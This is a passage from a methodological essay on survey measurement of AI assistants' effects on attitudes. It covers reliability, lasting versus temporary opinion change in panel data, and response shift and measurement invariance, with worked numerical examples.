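As Alwin notes, error does make differences between averages harder to detect, because it increases the variance of answers. On the seven-point question, the answers have an SD of 1.5, but the true scores have an SD of only 1.5 × √0.66 = 1.22. An effect of 0.10 SD in true scores is therefore 0.12 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.11 points either side of the estimate if measurement were perfect, and 0.13 points with the actual question. An estimate of 0.12 would therefore be statistically significant only with perfect measurement. To make up for the error, the study would need about one and a half times as many people.

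Error also shrinks standardised effects. Researchers usually divide the difference between groups by the SD of the answers, which error has inflated. The effect of 0.12 points then becomes 0.12 / 1.5 = 0.08 SD, though it is 0.10 SD in true scores. In general:

standardised effect in answers = standardised effect in true scores × √reliability

Two studies could find the same real change but report different standardised effects because one used a more reliable measure. It helps if they also report the effect in scale points and the measure's reliability.

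Yes-or-no outcomes are an exception, because random slips bias the measured difference between groups. Suppose an assistant raises the share of people who support a tax from 40 to 50 per cent, and one person in ten in each group ticks the wrong box. The measured share will be 42 per cent without the assistant and 50 per cent with it, so a 10-point effect looks like an 8-point effect. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only whether people's answers matched the model's, so slips of this kind would have made the effect they found look smaller than it was. A similar bias occurs at the ends of a scale, where someone whose true position is the maximum of 7 can only err downward.

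### More questions and repeated baselines

Researchers can reduce error by asking several questions about the same attitude, or by asking the same question several times both before and after the period of AI use. The table shows how much this could help if each question has a reliability of 0.66, the true scores have a stability of 0.91, and all errors are independent.

| Measure before and after use | Reliability | Real share of variance in changes | Smallest reliable change on a seven-point scale | How an effect of 0.10 SD in true scores appears |
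|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, one round | 0.66 | 15% | 2.4 points | 0.081 SD |
| One question, average of two rounds | 0.80 | 26% | 1.7 points | 0.089 SD |
| Five questions, one round | 0.91 | 47% | 1.1 points | 0.095 SD |
| Five questions, average of two rounds | 0.95 | 64% | 0.8 points | 0.098 SD |

Asking five questions instead of one helps most with measuring change in individuals. A person's score then has to change by 1.1 points, rather than 2.4, before researchers can be fairly confident that the change is real. The standardised effect for the group improves much less.

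Real scales will usually be less reliable than this. Five statements about a sugar tax never measure exactly the same thing, and errors within one sitting are not fully independent. Alwin points out that people have habits in using rating scales, such as favouring one part of the scale, which affect all their answers. This can make a scale look more reliable than it is, because consistent habits look like consistent attitudes.

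Researchers often estimate a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how well the scale's questions agree with one another in a single wave. For panels, *A General Approach for Estimating Scale-Score Reliability* describes applying the three-wave approach to the scale's total score instead. Errors that several questions share within one wave then don't distort the estimate, and the questions needn't all measure exactly the same thing.

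Repeated baselines also make the estimate of the average effect more precise. If the retest correlation is 0.60, subtracting each person's baseline answer from their follow-up answer reduces the uncertainty by about 11 per cent compared with using the follow-up alone. Subtraction removes lasting differences between people but adds the baseline's error. A regression that gives the baseline answer less weight reduces the uncertainty by 20 per cent, or by 25 per cent if it uses the average of two baseline rounds.

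The two rounds of questions should be close enough together that few views change between them, but far enough apart that people don't just repeat an answer they remember. Both should finish well before people start using the assistant, because repeating a question might make people cling to their first answer, as Frantzi and colleagues feared.

### When the model's assumptions fail

Heise's method assumes that each true score depends on earlier ones only through the true score at the previous wave. It also assumes that reliability is the same at every wave, and that errors are unrelated to true scores and to errors at other waves.

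The formula for reliability sometimes fails in an obvious way. Hout and Hastings got a reliability of 10.0, when the maximum is 1, for answers about confidence in the people running the executive branch of the US government. The 2008 election had replaced those people, so answers from 2006 and 2010 were almost uncorrelated, and the formula divides by that correlation.

Failures that give believable numbers are more dangerous. In *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) counted the articles that a citation index listed for 240 chemists in each of four years. A four-wave version of Heise's model fitted the counts almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.65 and a stability of 0.95. But clerical mistakes seemed unlikely to account for a third of the variance in a published index. Hargens and colleagues then counted one year's articles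 again in a different index. Their preferred analysis put the reliability at about 0.94 and the correlation between the chemists' true output in one year and the next at only about 0.64.

They concluded that each chemist had a fairly lasting tendency to publish, with real ups and downs from year to year. The original model had counted those ups and downs as error. Attitudes could behave the same way if people's views fluctuate around settled dispositions. Heise's method would then underestimate how reliable the question is and overestimate how stable people's views are. Researchers might conclude that an assistant's users had barely changed when many had changed for a while.

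Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, shows how much an error in estimated reliability can change estimated stability. If the correlations between adjacent waves are 0.65 and the correlation between the first and last is 0.60, Heise's formulas give a reliability of 0.70 and a stability of 0.92 from one wave to the next. If the true reliability were 0.90, the stability would be only 0.72.

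Long suggests checking the assumption by predicting the third answer from the first two, and rejecting it if the first answer still improves the prediction once the second is included. But measurement error alone can produce this result. In the example with correlations of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.40, the first answer has a coefficient of 0.19 even if Heise's model is exactly right. This happens because the second answer is an imperfect record of the person's position at that time, and the first answer adds information about that position.

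Cernat, Lugtig and colleagues (2014) report some reassuring evidence in *Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models*. They tested the assumptions on 11 measures from a British panel, using two separate five-wave periods for each. Letting true scores also depend directly on the wave before last did not give the best fit in any of the 22 cases, though in six cases the researchers couldn't get usable estimates for that version. But the chemists' example also shows that a good fit doesn't prove the model right.

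Allowing errors in neighbouring waves to be correlated gave the best fit in four of the 22 cases. For people's views of their own finances, this lowered the estimated reliability from 0.66 to 0.59 and raised the estimated stability from 0.85 to 0.91. Such correlations can arise because people remember their previous answers, which makes a question look more reliable than it is. This may partly explain why Alwin and Krosnick found an average reliability of about 0.72 in panels with waves roughly two months apart or less, and 0.51 in panels with waves two years apart. But the questions also differed between the panels, and over two years the method is more likely to count temporary changes of view as error.

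The assumption of constant reliability may fail if AI use makes people's views more extreme. True scores would then vary more while the error stayed the same, so reliability would rise. In 1970, David Wiley and James Wiley proposed an alternative that assumes constant error variance. For the middle wave, it gives the same reliability as Heise's method. Analysts use that reliability to calculate the error variance, then subtract the error variance from the variance of the answers in each of the other waves.

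Suppose the correlations are again 0.50, 0.52 and 0.40, but the SD of the answers grows from 1.4 to 1.5 to 1.6. At the middle wave, the error variance is 0.35 × 1.5² = 0.79. Under Wiley and Wiley's assumption, the reliability rises from 0.60 to 0.65 to 0.69, and the stabilities are 0.80 and 0.78. Heise's method gave 0.77 and 0.80, so which interval shows more change depends on the method.

Alwin doubts that error variance is always constant either, because error depends on the people answering as well as on the question. If the standard deviation of the answers stays the same across waves, the two methods agree. With four or more waves, analysts can estimate the reliability of the middle waves without either assumption.

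Uncertainty about reliability matters much more for measuring individual changes than average ones. With a retest correlation of 0.60, raising the assumed reliability from 0.65 to 0.80 raises the share of variance in individual changes that reflects real change from about 13 to 50 per cent. An average effect of 0.10 SD in true scores would appear as 0.081 SD in observed scores at the lower reliability and 0.089 SD at the higher.

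## Separating lasting change from temporary movement

A real change of view may fade or last. Sociologists have studied which is more common in ordinary life, using data from people surveyed at least three times.

### Two models of change

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, express the two possibilities as equations. In their active updating model, each answer builds on the last:

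yᵢₜ = yᵢₜ₋₁ + vᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is person i's answer at wave t, and vᵢₜ is whatever has moved it since the previous wave. Because each answer is the starting point for the next, a change stays until something reverses it. In the settled dispositions model, every answer starts from a fixed personal baseline, Uᵢ:

yᵢₜ = Uᵢ + vᵢₜ

News from the morning of a survey can push an answer far from the baseline, but it has no effect on the answer at the next wave.

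If a person answered 4 in January and 6 in June, the active updating model predicts a 6 in December. The settled dispositions model predicts a 5, because either earlier answer could have been the unusual one, and their average is the best available estimate of the person's baseline.

Across a whole sample, the correlation between the first and last waves, which Heise's method also uses, can help distinguish lasting change from temporary movement. Suppose answers in neighbouring waves correlate at 0.60. If each person's baseline is fixed, answers from January and December should also correlate at 0.60. If changes carry forward, that correlation should be lower, perhaps 0.45.

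Kiley and Vaisey combine the two models in one equation, which predicts the third answer from the first two:

E(yᵢ₃) = α + φβyᵢ₂ + (1 − φ)βyᵢ₁

The intercept, α, absorbs any shift that everyone shares. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the second answer's share of the weight. With fixed baselines, the first two answers are equally useful, so φ is 0.5. φ is 1 under pure updating with perfect measurement, because the first answer adds nothing once the second is known. The table shows the result for three sets of correlations, assuming the spread of answers is the same at each wave.

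| January–June | June–December | January–December | Weight on June | Weight on January | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |

Random error in answers pulls φ toward 0.5 because it looks the same as a change that fades. By Heise's formula, the middle row could result entirely from lasting change, measured by a question with a reliability of 0.80. The pull is stronger for a typical attitude question. With a reliability of 0.66 and a stability of 0.90 between waves, φ would be only 0.60 even if every real change lasted. A low φ is therefore good evidence that most changes in answers don't last, but much weaker evidence that most changes in the underlying attitudes fade.

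### How much ordinary change lasts

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of Americans three times each, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 questions, the data gave no reason to prefer a value other than 0.5.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched between yes and no from the first wave to the second. If they were all varying around a baseline, about half (129) would have repeated their new answer at the third wave. But 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey attribute the extra 18 or so to lasting change.

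That is probably too few. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 people (37 + 110) would have kept the new answer. But 37 people are less than 2 per cent of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change involved under 1 per cent of people on most questions and never more than 5 per cent. Even if those figures should be doubled for the same reason, lasting change was rare.

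The method only uses people's first two answers to predict their third, so it learns little from someone who answers the same way twice and then changes. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, therefore fitted structural equation models, which try to reproduce the averages, variances and correlations of all three waves at once. Their general model lets each answer depend on both the previous answer and a fixed baseline:

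yᵢ₃ = α₃ + ρyᵢ₂ + Uᵢ + εᵢ₃

with a matching equation for the second wave. If the data fit just as well with ρ set to zero, changes are not carrying forward.

They analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 datasets from the 183 questions. The settled-dispositions model fitted best in 71 per cent of these and the active-updating model in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. But their criterion favours settled dispositions, the simpler model, unless the evidence against it is strong, and each panel has only about a third of the pooled sample. Some of the 71 per cent may therefore be cases in which a few people changed permanently but the panel was too small to detect it.

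The pattern may also hold over intervals closer to those of an AI study. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, asked about 400 people in Germany 47 questions in waves two to three months apart. Answers to only four questions showed lasting change. But the study could easily have missed small changes because it had so few participants and covered such a short period.

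### Who changes, and on what

Young adults changed somewhat more than older adults. Of the 108 questions on which Kiley and Vaisey found any updating, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference by age, mostly with change concentrated among younger people. On whether people can be trusted, and on whether respondents considered themselves liberal or conservative, there was no sign of updating after age 30. On eight questions, change was concentrated among older people. One of these was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people may not think about seriously until their own parents are old.

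Updating also varied by topic. It appeared in answers to all six questions about gay rights, in years when leading politicians were changing their positions on same-sex marriage. Opinions on gender roles, race and civil liberties mostly looked settled by adulthood.

Changes in what people did were more likely to last than changes in private opinions. In the 2021 analysis, the evidence favoured updating in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home, and going to a bar. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that such changes have support from outside the person. A gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, and a person who starts going to church makes friends there who expect them to return. An opinion about a sugar tax has no such support, unless the person keeps consulting an assistant that favours the same view.

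The highest φ, 0.95, was for confidence in the people running the executive branch, in the panel that began in 2008. People's answers changed after that year's election and stayed changed because the new administration remained in office. A high φ can therefore reflect a lasting change in what people are asked about.

### A shift that everyone shares

The biggest limitation of this method for studying AI is that a change that moves everyone by the same amount does not affect φ or the correlations used to estimate it.

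Opinions on legalising marijuana show that this matters in practice. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating and concluded that public support had grown mainly because younger generations were replacing older ones. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024) give the full pattern of answers for 2,148 members of the same panels. Those counts give a φ of about 0.56, yet support among these people rose from 44 per cent at their first interview to 51 per cent at their third, four years later, which generational replacement can't explain because they are the same individuals.

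### What longer panels find

Four years may be too short to see most lasting change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch cites evidence that attitudes shift after major life transitions, and few people go through one in any four-year period. Some effects are also delayed. A person's childhood may influence their views about families only once they have children, but active updating assumes that the past affects their current answer only through their previous one.

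Lersch instead modelled each person's responses as a straight line with its own starting point and slope, plus random fluctuation, using panels that ran for up to 36 years. A slope of zero means a settled disposition. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, settled dispositions for 112, and active updating for none. They also note that Lersch didn't measure the life transitions directly, so it remains an inference that the transitions caused the slopes.

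Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because each asked whether people change, not how much. The average change in Lersch's data was only about 0.07 SD over ten years. Edelmann and colleagues also analysed 609 questions from seven panels, setting aside random fluctuation and estimating how much of the remaining variance came from people changing during the study. The median share across questions was 9 per cent and the maximum was 26 per cent. Stable differences between people accounted for the rest.

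That resolution seems fair, because most attitudes drift a little over decades and a short panel can easily miss that drift. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped the last wave from each person's record, the share of variance due to change usually fell, which supports Lersch's point about longer panels.

These results give a rough standard for judging AI studies. If five months with an assistant permanently shifted an attitude by 0.10 SD, that would be more than people's attitudes typically move in a decade. A study claiming such a shift would need strong evidence, but the claim isn't absurd. Most influences push people's views in different directions at different times, while an assistant with a consistent lean might push them the same way every day.

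### What three waves cannot show

Researchers who have established that attitudes in a panel changed, and that the change lasted, may still not know whether many people changed a little or a few changed a lot. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, investigated this by simulating a million populations that varied in the share of people changing, the size and direction of change, and the level of reliability. They kept the populations whose answers closely resembled the real answers about marijuana.

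The direction of change was fairly consistent across the 911 populations that remained, with a median of 82 per cent of changers moving toward support. The number of changers and the distance they moved varied widely. Populations in which many people had moved slightly fitted the data about as well as populations in which a small group had moved a long way.

Identifying the individuals who had changed was harder still. Even when the researchers knew exactly how the simulated data were generated, they correctly identified a median of only 43 per cent of those who had changed on marijuana and 36 per cent on abortion. For a question about immigration spending, with 17 waves, the figure was 61 per cent. More waves and more reliable questions improved the results.

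These simulations treated every real change as permanent, so they don't test how well three waves can tell lasting change from temporary change. But they do give reason to be cautious about claims about how individuals changed. If an assistant's users are on average 0.1 SD more favourable to a tax a year later, a three-wave study can't show whether the assistant shifted all of them slightly or a few of them a lot.

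### Following an effect after people stop using the assistant

An experiment makes the problem easier, because researchers know when AI use began and can decide when it ends. They can then measure the difference between users and the control group during use, just after use stops, and months later.

Suppose support for a sugar tax is 0.30 points higher among users than in the control group during the last week of use. A week after they stop, the difference is 0.20 points, and six months later it is 0.10. The first drop suggests that a third of the effect depended on recent conversations, and the second suggests that half of the rest faded more slowly.

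Persistence at six months is then either 33 per cent or 50 per cent, depending on whether the initial effect is measured during use or just after. Both figures are legitimate, but researchers have to state which one they are reporting. The timing of the measurement just after use also matters. If participants answer an hour after their last conversation, the assistant's arguments may still be fresh in their minds, and the result will mostly repeat the measurement during use.

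### Fading to zero or levelling off

With only two measurements of an effect, researchers can't tell where it is heading. Suppose an assistant raises support for a policy by 4.0 points on a 100-point scale, and a month after people stop using it the effect is 1.3 points. One possibility is exponential decay to zero, in which the effect loses the same proportion every month. The proportion remaining after one month is 1.3 / 4.0 = 0.325, so after three months the effect would be:

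4.0 × 0.325³ = 0.14 points

Another possibility is that the temporary part has already gone and the remaining 1.3 points will stay. The effect after three months would then be 1.3 points, about nine times as large. An effect that decays toward some level in between would fit the first two measurements equally well. The general formula is:

effect after t months = L + (initial effect − L) × kᵗ

where L is the level at which the effect settles and k is the share of the temporary part that survives each month. Two measurements can't determine both L and k, so researchers need at least a third. The table shows what it would find at different times.

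| Time since use stopped | Fades to zero | Settles at 0.7 | Already level at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 weeks | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 0.14 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.3 |

At six weeks, the results expected under each possibility are still similar, so a third measurement then would do little to distinguish them. By three months they differ clearly, and waiting until six months adds little except more time for participants to drop out. But this timing depends on how fast the effect decays. An effect that halves every two months would need a much later follow-up. Since nobody knows the rate in advance, it is safer to plan several follow-ups at widening intervals, such as one week, one month, three months and a year.

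The third measurement also has to be precise. If answers have an SD of 25 points, baseline and later answers correlate at 0.60, and each group has 2,500 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the estimate. A three-month estimate of 0.7 would then have an interval from −0.4 to 1.8, which includes every column of the table. A study that can easily detect an initial effect of 4.0 points may therefore be far too small to show how much of that effect remains at three months.

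The effect of newspaper op-eds on readers' opinions seems to have levelled off in one experiment. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read op-eds or not and followed them for a month. The Cato Institute, where two of the researchers worked, reports that an op-ed about veterans raised agreement by 28 percentage points at first and 14 a month later. Those two figures alone don't show levelling off, since it would be reasonable to expect from them an effect of 7 points after another month.

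But the gap between readers and non-readers had already closed by about half after ten days, and then changed little up to day 30 (World Economic Forum, 2018). If the effect had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth of it would have been left by day 30. So part of it faded quickly and part lasted at least a month, though that part could still have faded later. These people read a single article, so the result is a weak guide to what happens after months of conversation.

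When an average shift levels off, individual users' shifts may have followed a different pattern. If 1.3 of the original 4.0 points remain, everyone may have kept about a third of their shift, or a third of the users may have kept all of theirs while the others returned to where they began.

### Separating moods from random error

The three-wave models above don't distinguish a passing mood from a careless click, since both disappear by the next wave. Researchers may want to separate them, because an assistant that changes people's views for only a few days could still affect how they vote that week, even though it isn't causing lasting drift.

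Latent state-trait models can do this if each wave includes several questions about the same attitude. They divide each answer into three parts:

answer = trait + state + error

The trait is the person's settled position, which stays the same throughout the study. The state is a temporary departure from it that affects all of that day's answers about the attitude. The error affects only one answer. Answers to two different questions therefore share the trait and the state if given on the same day, but only the trait if given months apart.

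Suppose different questions about the sugar tax correlate at 0.70 within a wave and at 0.55 between waves. If all the questions measure the attitude equally well, the trait accounts for 55 per cent of the variance in answers, the state for 70 − 55 = 15 per cent, and random error for the other 30 per cent. The comparison between waves uses different questions because someone who misreads a question in January may misread it again in June, and that would look like part of the trait.

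In the basic state-trait model, the trait can't change, so analysts have to add any lasting effect of the assistant to the model, for instance by letting the trait shift once after use begins. To distinguish such a shift from a long-lived state, they still need follow-ups well after use has stopped. State-trait models are most useful for describing how individuals vary. Comparing the groups at each follow-up is a simpler way to estimate the average effect and needs fewer assumptions.

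### What "lasting" means while people keep using the assistant

Most people who use an assistant every day don't stop after five months, and their continued use may be renewing the assistant's effect on them. If everyone in a panel is still using the assistant, researchers can't tell from more survey waves whether the effect would last without further use.

Random assignment can separate lasting change from temporary movement. After the first five months, researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of the users to stop using the assistant and the rest to continue. Suppose that six months later, support for the tax is 0.30 points above the control group's among those who continued and 0.10 points above it among those who stopped. A third of the effect then lasts without the assistant, and the rest depends on continued use.

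The 0.30 is useful for predicting public opinion in a country where most people keep using assistants, while the 0.10 is needed to judge whether assistants change what people care about in a way that would last after they stopped using them.

A study also needs to define how long a change must persist to count as lasting. If an assistant changes someone's view for eight months and the effect then wears off, a study with survey waves two months apart will find that the change persists from one wave to the next. The General Social Survey, with two years between waves, would record the same change as a brief departure from a stable baseline, or miss it entirely.

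## Checking that the questions keep their meaning

A follow-up survey a year after people stop using an assistant is of little use if they now understand the questions differently. Instrument drift is any change in how a measure works between waves that alters scores when the attitude has not changed. It can come from the survey itself, such as when a question is reworded or the survey moves from telephone to web. But even when the survey stays the same, people may come to understand a question or use its answer scale differently, which psychologists call response shift. Conversations with AI assistants could well cause response shift, since people often ask assistants to explain ideas.

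### A course that seemed to make people more dogmatic

George Howard and his colleagues introduced the term in 1979, after a puzzling result. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) describes how Howard's team evaluated an Air Force communication skills course that was meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated their own dogmatism before and after the course, and the ratings went up. When the team interviewed them, participants said the course had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start.

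For example, a participant might have rated their own dogmatism 3 out of 7 before the course. After learning what dogmatism looks like in conversation, they think they should have answered 6 and have since improved to 4. Their recorded score rises by one point, even though they have improved by two points by their new standard.

Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues had described the same problem in 1976, in research on organisations. They distinguished three types of change, which Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980) explain in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*. Alpha change is real change, measured while the person's scale and understanding of the subject stay the same. In beta change, the person's scale moves, so that they rate identical behaviour 2 the first time and 3 the next. In gamma change, the person's basic understanding of the subject changes.

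Health researchers now usually follow Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, who combined these ideas in 1999 and distinguished three kinds of response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give an example of each:

- Recalibration is a change in the standard by which people choose an answer. Someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of renal colic they can imagine much worse, and they rate the same back pain 3.
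- Reprioritisation is a change in how much the parts of a thing count toward the whole. After a car crash that leaves permanent disabilities, good relationships may matter more to someone's quality of life, and physical ability less.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the thing itself means to people. After a period of depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of their mental health, when they used to think of it as physical.

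An assistant could cause any of these. Suppose a survey asks people how far they agree that a sugar tax is fair to poorer households. In January, one person takes "fair" to mean that nobody pays a larger share of their income than anyone else. Poorer households would pay a larger share, so the person answers 3. In the spring, an assistant explains that fairness can also depend on who benefits, and points out that poorer households suffer more from diet-related illness. In June, the person answers 5. They are no keener on the tax and would still vote the same way in a referendum, but they now take "fair" to mean something different.

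### Splitting an answer into three parts

To look for response shift in survey data, researchers need a more detailed version of the equation "answer = true score + error". For each question on a multi-item scale, they assume that:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is what all the questions on the scale have in common. It has no natural unit, so analysts choose one, and they usually set the average attitude in the first wave to zero. The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is at zero. The loading is how many points the answer rises, on average, for each one-unit rise in the attitude. If a question has an intercept of 4.0 and a loading of 1.2, people one unit above the first-wave average will answer 5.2 on average.

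Measurement invariance means each question has the same intercept and loading in every wave and group. People with the same attitude then give the same answer on average, regardless of wave or group.

To test whether questions keep their meaning, analysts add restrictions to a model one at a time and check whether it still fits the data about as well. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual order. The first model requires only that the same questions measure the same attitude everywhere, the second also requires equal loadings, and the third adds equal intercepts. Frans Oort linked each kind of failure to a kind of response shift. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) explains these links in less technical terms.

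| What should stay the same | Response shift suggested by a failure | What researchers can no longer compare |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions belong to the attitude | Reconceptualisation | Anything |
| The loadings | Reprioritisation | Averages, and how strongly the attitude relates to other things |
| The intercepts | Recalibration | Averages |

If only the intercept test fails, researchers can still compare how closely age is related to support for the tax in January and in June, but they can't say how much average support has changed. Since most claims about AI and attitudes are about averages, a study usually needs to pass all three tests.

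For questions with only a few possible answers, analysts often replace the intercept in the third test with thresholds. A threshold is the level of attitude at which people move from one answer to the next, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree". If a user comes to reserve "strongly agree" for campaigners, only the top threshold rises. The intercepts could still be equal after this change, because it affects only strong supporters.

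Analysts can also require equal error variances. Comparisons of averages don't depend on this, but Wiley and Wiley's method for estimating reliability does.

Researchers used to rely on a chi-square test to decide whether the fit had become worse, but in a large survey this test rejects a model over trivial differences. Many now use the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, and accept a restriction if the index falls by no more than about 0.01. But neither rule directly measures how many points the drift adds to the estimated effect, which is what matters here.

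### How much of a rise is drift

Suppose that four questions measure support for the sugar tax, each with a loading of 1. Between January and June, average support really rises by 0.10 points. Over the same period the intercept of the fairness question rises by 0.40, because users have started to think about fairness differently. Three of the questions then rise by 0.10 and the fairness question by 0.50. The average of the four rises by:

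(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.20 points

Half of that is real and half is drift. Oort's method does the same calculation for any set of loadings and intercepts. With the average attitude set to zero in the first wave, the change in the average answer to a question is:

old loading × change in attitude + change in loading × change in attitude + change in intercept

The first term is real change and the other two are response shift. A change in a loading matters little when the attitude has barely changed. If the fairness question's loading had risen from 1.0 to 1.4 and its intercept had stayed the same, the question's average would have risen by an extra 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 points, and the scale's by only 0.01. When the expected effects are small, changed intercepts are a greater danger than changed loadings.

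The calculation assumes that the three questions that moved together kept their meaning, which the data can't confirm. The averages would be exactly the same if support had really risen by 0.50 and the intercepts of those three questions had fallen by 0.40. Analysts generally prefer the first explanation because it involves one change in meaning instead of three, which is reasonable but could be wrong.

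If all four intercepts rise by 0.40, the data are the same as if support had risen by 0.40 and no intercept had changed. The scale then passes every invariance test, so these tests detect only drift that affects some questions more than others. Howard's participants seem to have changed their standard for dogmatism as a whole, and the tests might well have failed to detect that.

A third ambiguity matters especially for AI, because an intercept can change without people reinterpreting the question. Suppose an assistant convinces users that the tax is fair to poorer households, in the same sense of "fair" as before, and changes none of their other views. Answers to the fairness question will also rise by more than answers to the other three. Labelling this real change in belief as drift would hide an effect of the assistant. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current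 response shift methods*, point out more generally that a mismatch between the change in answers and the change in the underlying attitude is necessary for response shift but doesn't prove it, so researchers first have to rule out other explanations.

### Drift that the control group shares

A control group removes some drift. If a national argument about obesity changes how everyone understands fairness, it should raise users' and non-users' answers equally, so the change cancels when researchers subtract one group's answers from the other's. Drift that the assistant causes doesn't cancel, because it occurs only among users. In the table, the national argument raises the fairness question's intercept by 0.20 in both groups, and the assistant raises it by a further 0.40 among users.

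| Source of change in the four-question average | Users | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change in support | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Drift caused by the national argument | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Drift caused by the assistant | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The study would report an effect of 0.20, twice the real one, even with perfect random assignment. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) compares the problem to measuring one group in miles and the other in kilometres. Random assignment justifies attributing a difference in answers to the assistant, but the assistant may have changed how people answer rather than what they think.

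Shared drift cancels completely only when it affects intercepts alone. If the national argument raises every loading by a fifth in both groups, the measured difference between the groups also grows by a fifth. A real effect of 0.10 then appears as 0.12, though an effect of zero still appears as zero.

For these reasons, researchers have to test invariance between groups as well as between waves. In an experiment, the test between groups at follow-up matters more, because random assignment already ensures that both groups understood the questions in much the same way at the start. Some studies omit this test. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue*, an analysis of three randomised trials, acknowledges that it did not require the measure to work the same way in treated and untreated patients, and that directly comparing their underlying fatigue was therefore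 unwarranted.

Researchers can also estimate the drift with a margin of error, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. Suppose each of the four questions has an SD of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.66, and their errors are independent. With 1,000 people in each group, researchers can compare the fairness question with the average of the other three and estimate the difference in drift to within about 0.09 points. A shift of 0.40 points would be easy to detect, and a shift too small to detect would typically add no more than about 0.02 points to the four-question average. With 100 people in each group, the margin is 0.28 points, and undetected drift could add 0.07 points to the average. That is more than half of the 0.12 points that an effect of 0.10 SD in true scores represents on a question like this.

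### What happened in trials of psychological treatment

Psychological treatment is a useful comparison because therapists often try to change how patients think about their problems. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, applied Oort's method to four randomised trials, combining two that tested the same online therapy for insomnia. They expected response shift only among treated patients, and expected it to change the estimated benefits substantially. The table shows the standardised change in the treated groups.

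| Treatment | People analysed | What shifted | Change if the shift is ignored | Change after allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online therapy for insomnia | 163 | The intercept for "difficulty staying asleep" fell, in the treated group only | −1.92 | −1.75 |
| Group therapy on personal meaning for cancer survivors | 89 | The loading for relationship with God or a higher order rose in the treated group and fell in the control group | +0.53 | +0.52 |
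| Online therapy for depression in people with diabetes | 146 | The loading for depressed mood fell in both groups | −1.51 | −1.58 |

Signs of response shift appeared in all three datasets, but in two of them it also occurred in the control group. Adjusting for it made little difference to the overall results, even though the shift could be large for a single part of the questionnaire. In the diabetes trial, the shift among treated patients altered the depressed-mood score by 0.96 SD, yet the estimate for depression as a whole changed by only 0.07.

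This is fairly reassuring for trials of therapy but less so for studies of AI. A distortion of 0.17 hardly matters next to an improvement of nearly 2, but an AI study may be looking for an effect of about 0.10 SD. Drift would be negligible there too if it tends to be a fixed proportion of the real effect, which was about a tenth in the insomnia trial, but nobody has shown that the proportion is fixed. An assistant that explains concepts without arguing for anything might change what people mean by their answers more than it changes their attitudes.

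The samples were also small. Verdam and colleagues calculate that their overall test for response shift had only a 37 to 55 per cent chance of detecting medium-sized shifts. In the diabetes trial that test found no shift, but they still searched for individual shifts, which makes false positives more likely. They also left out patients who had attended too few sessions, so the groups were no longer purely random.

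The insomnia result shows how hard it is to tell whether patients came to understand a question differently or the treatment helped that symptom in particular. Among treated patients, "difficulty staying asleep" fell further than any of the other six symptoms, from 3.17 to 1.38 on a five-point scale. Patients may have learned that waking briefly at night is normal and stopped counting it as a difficulty, as Verdam and colleagues suggest. But the therapy also limited patients' time in bed so that they would be asleep for more of it, and this may have reduced night waking more than the other symptoms. The researchers propose checking patients' reports against physical recordings of sleep, but there is no equivalent recording for an attitude to a tax.

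### Relying on the questions that held steady

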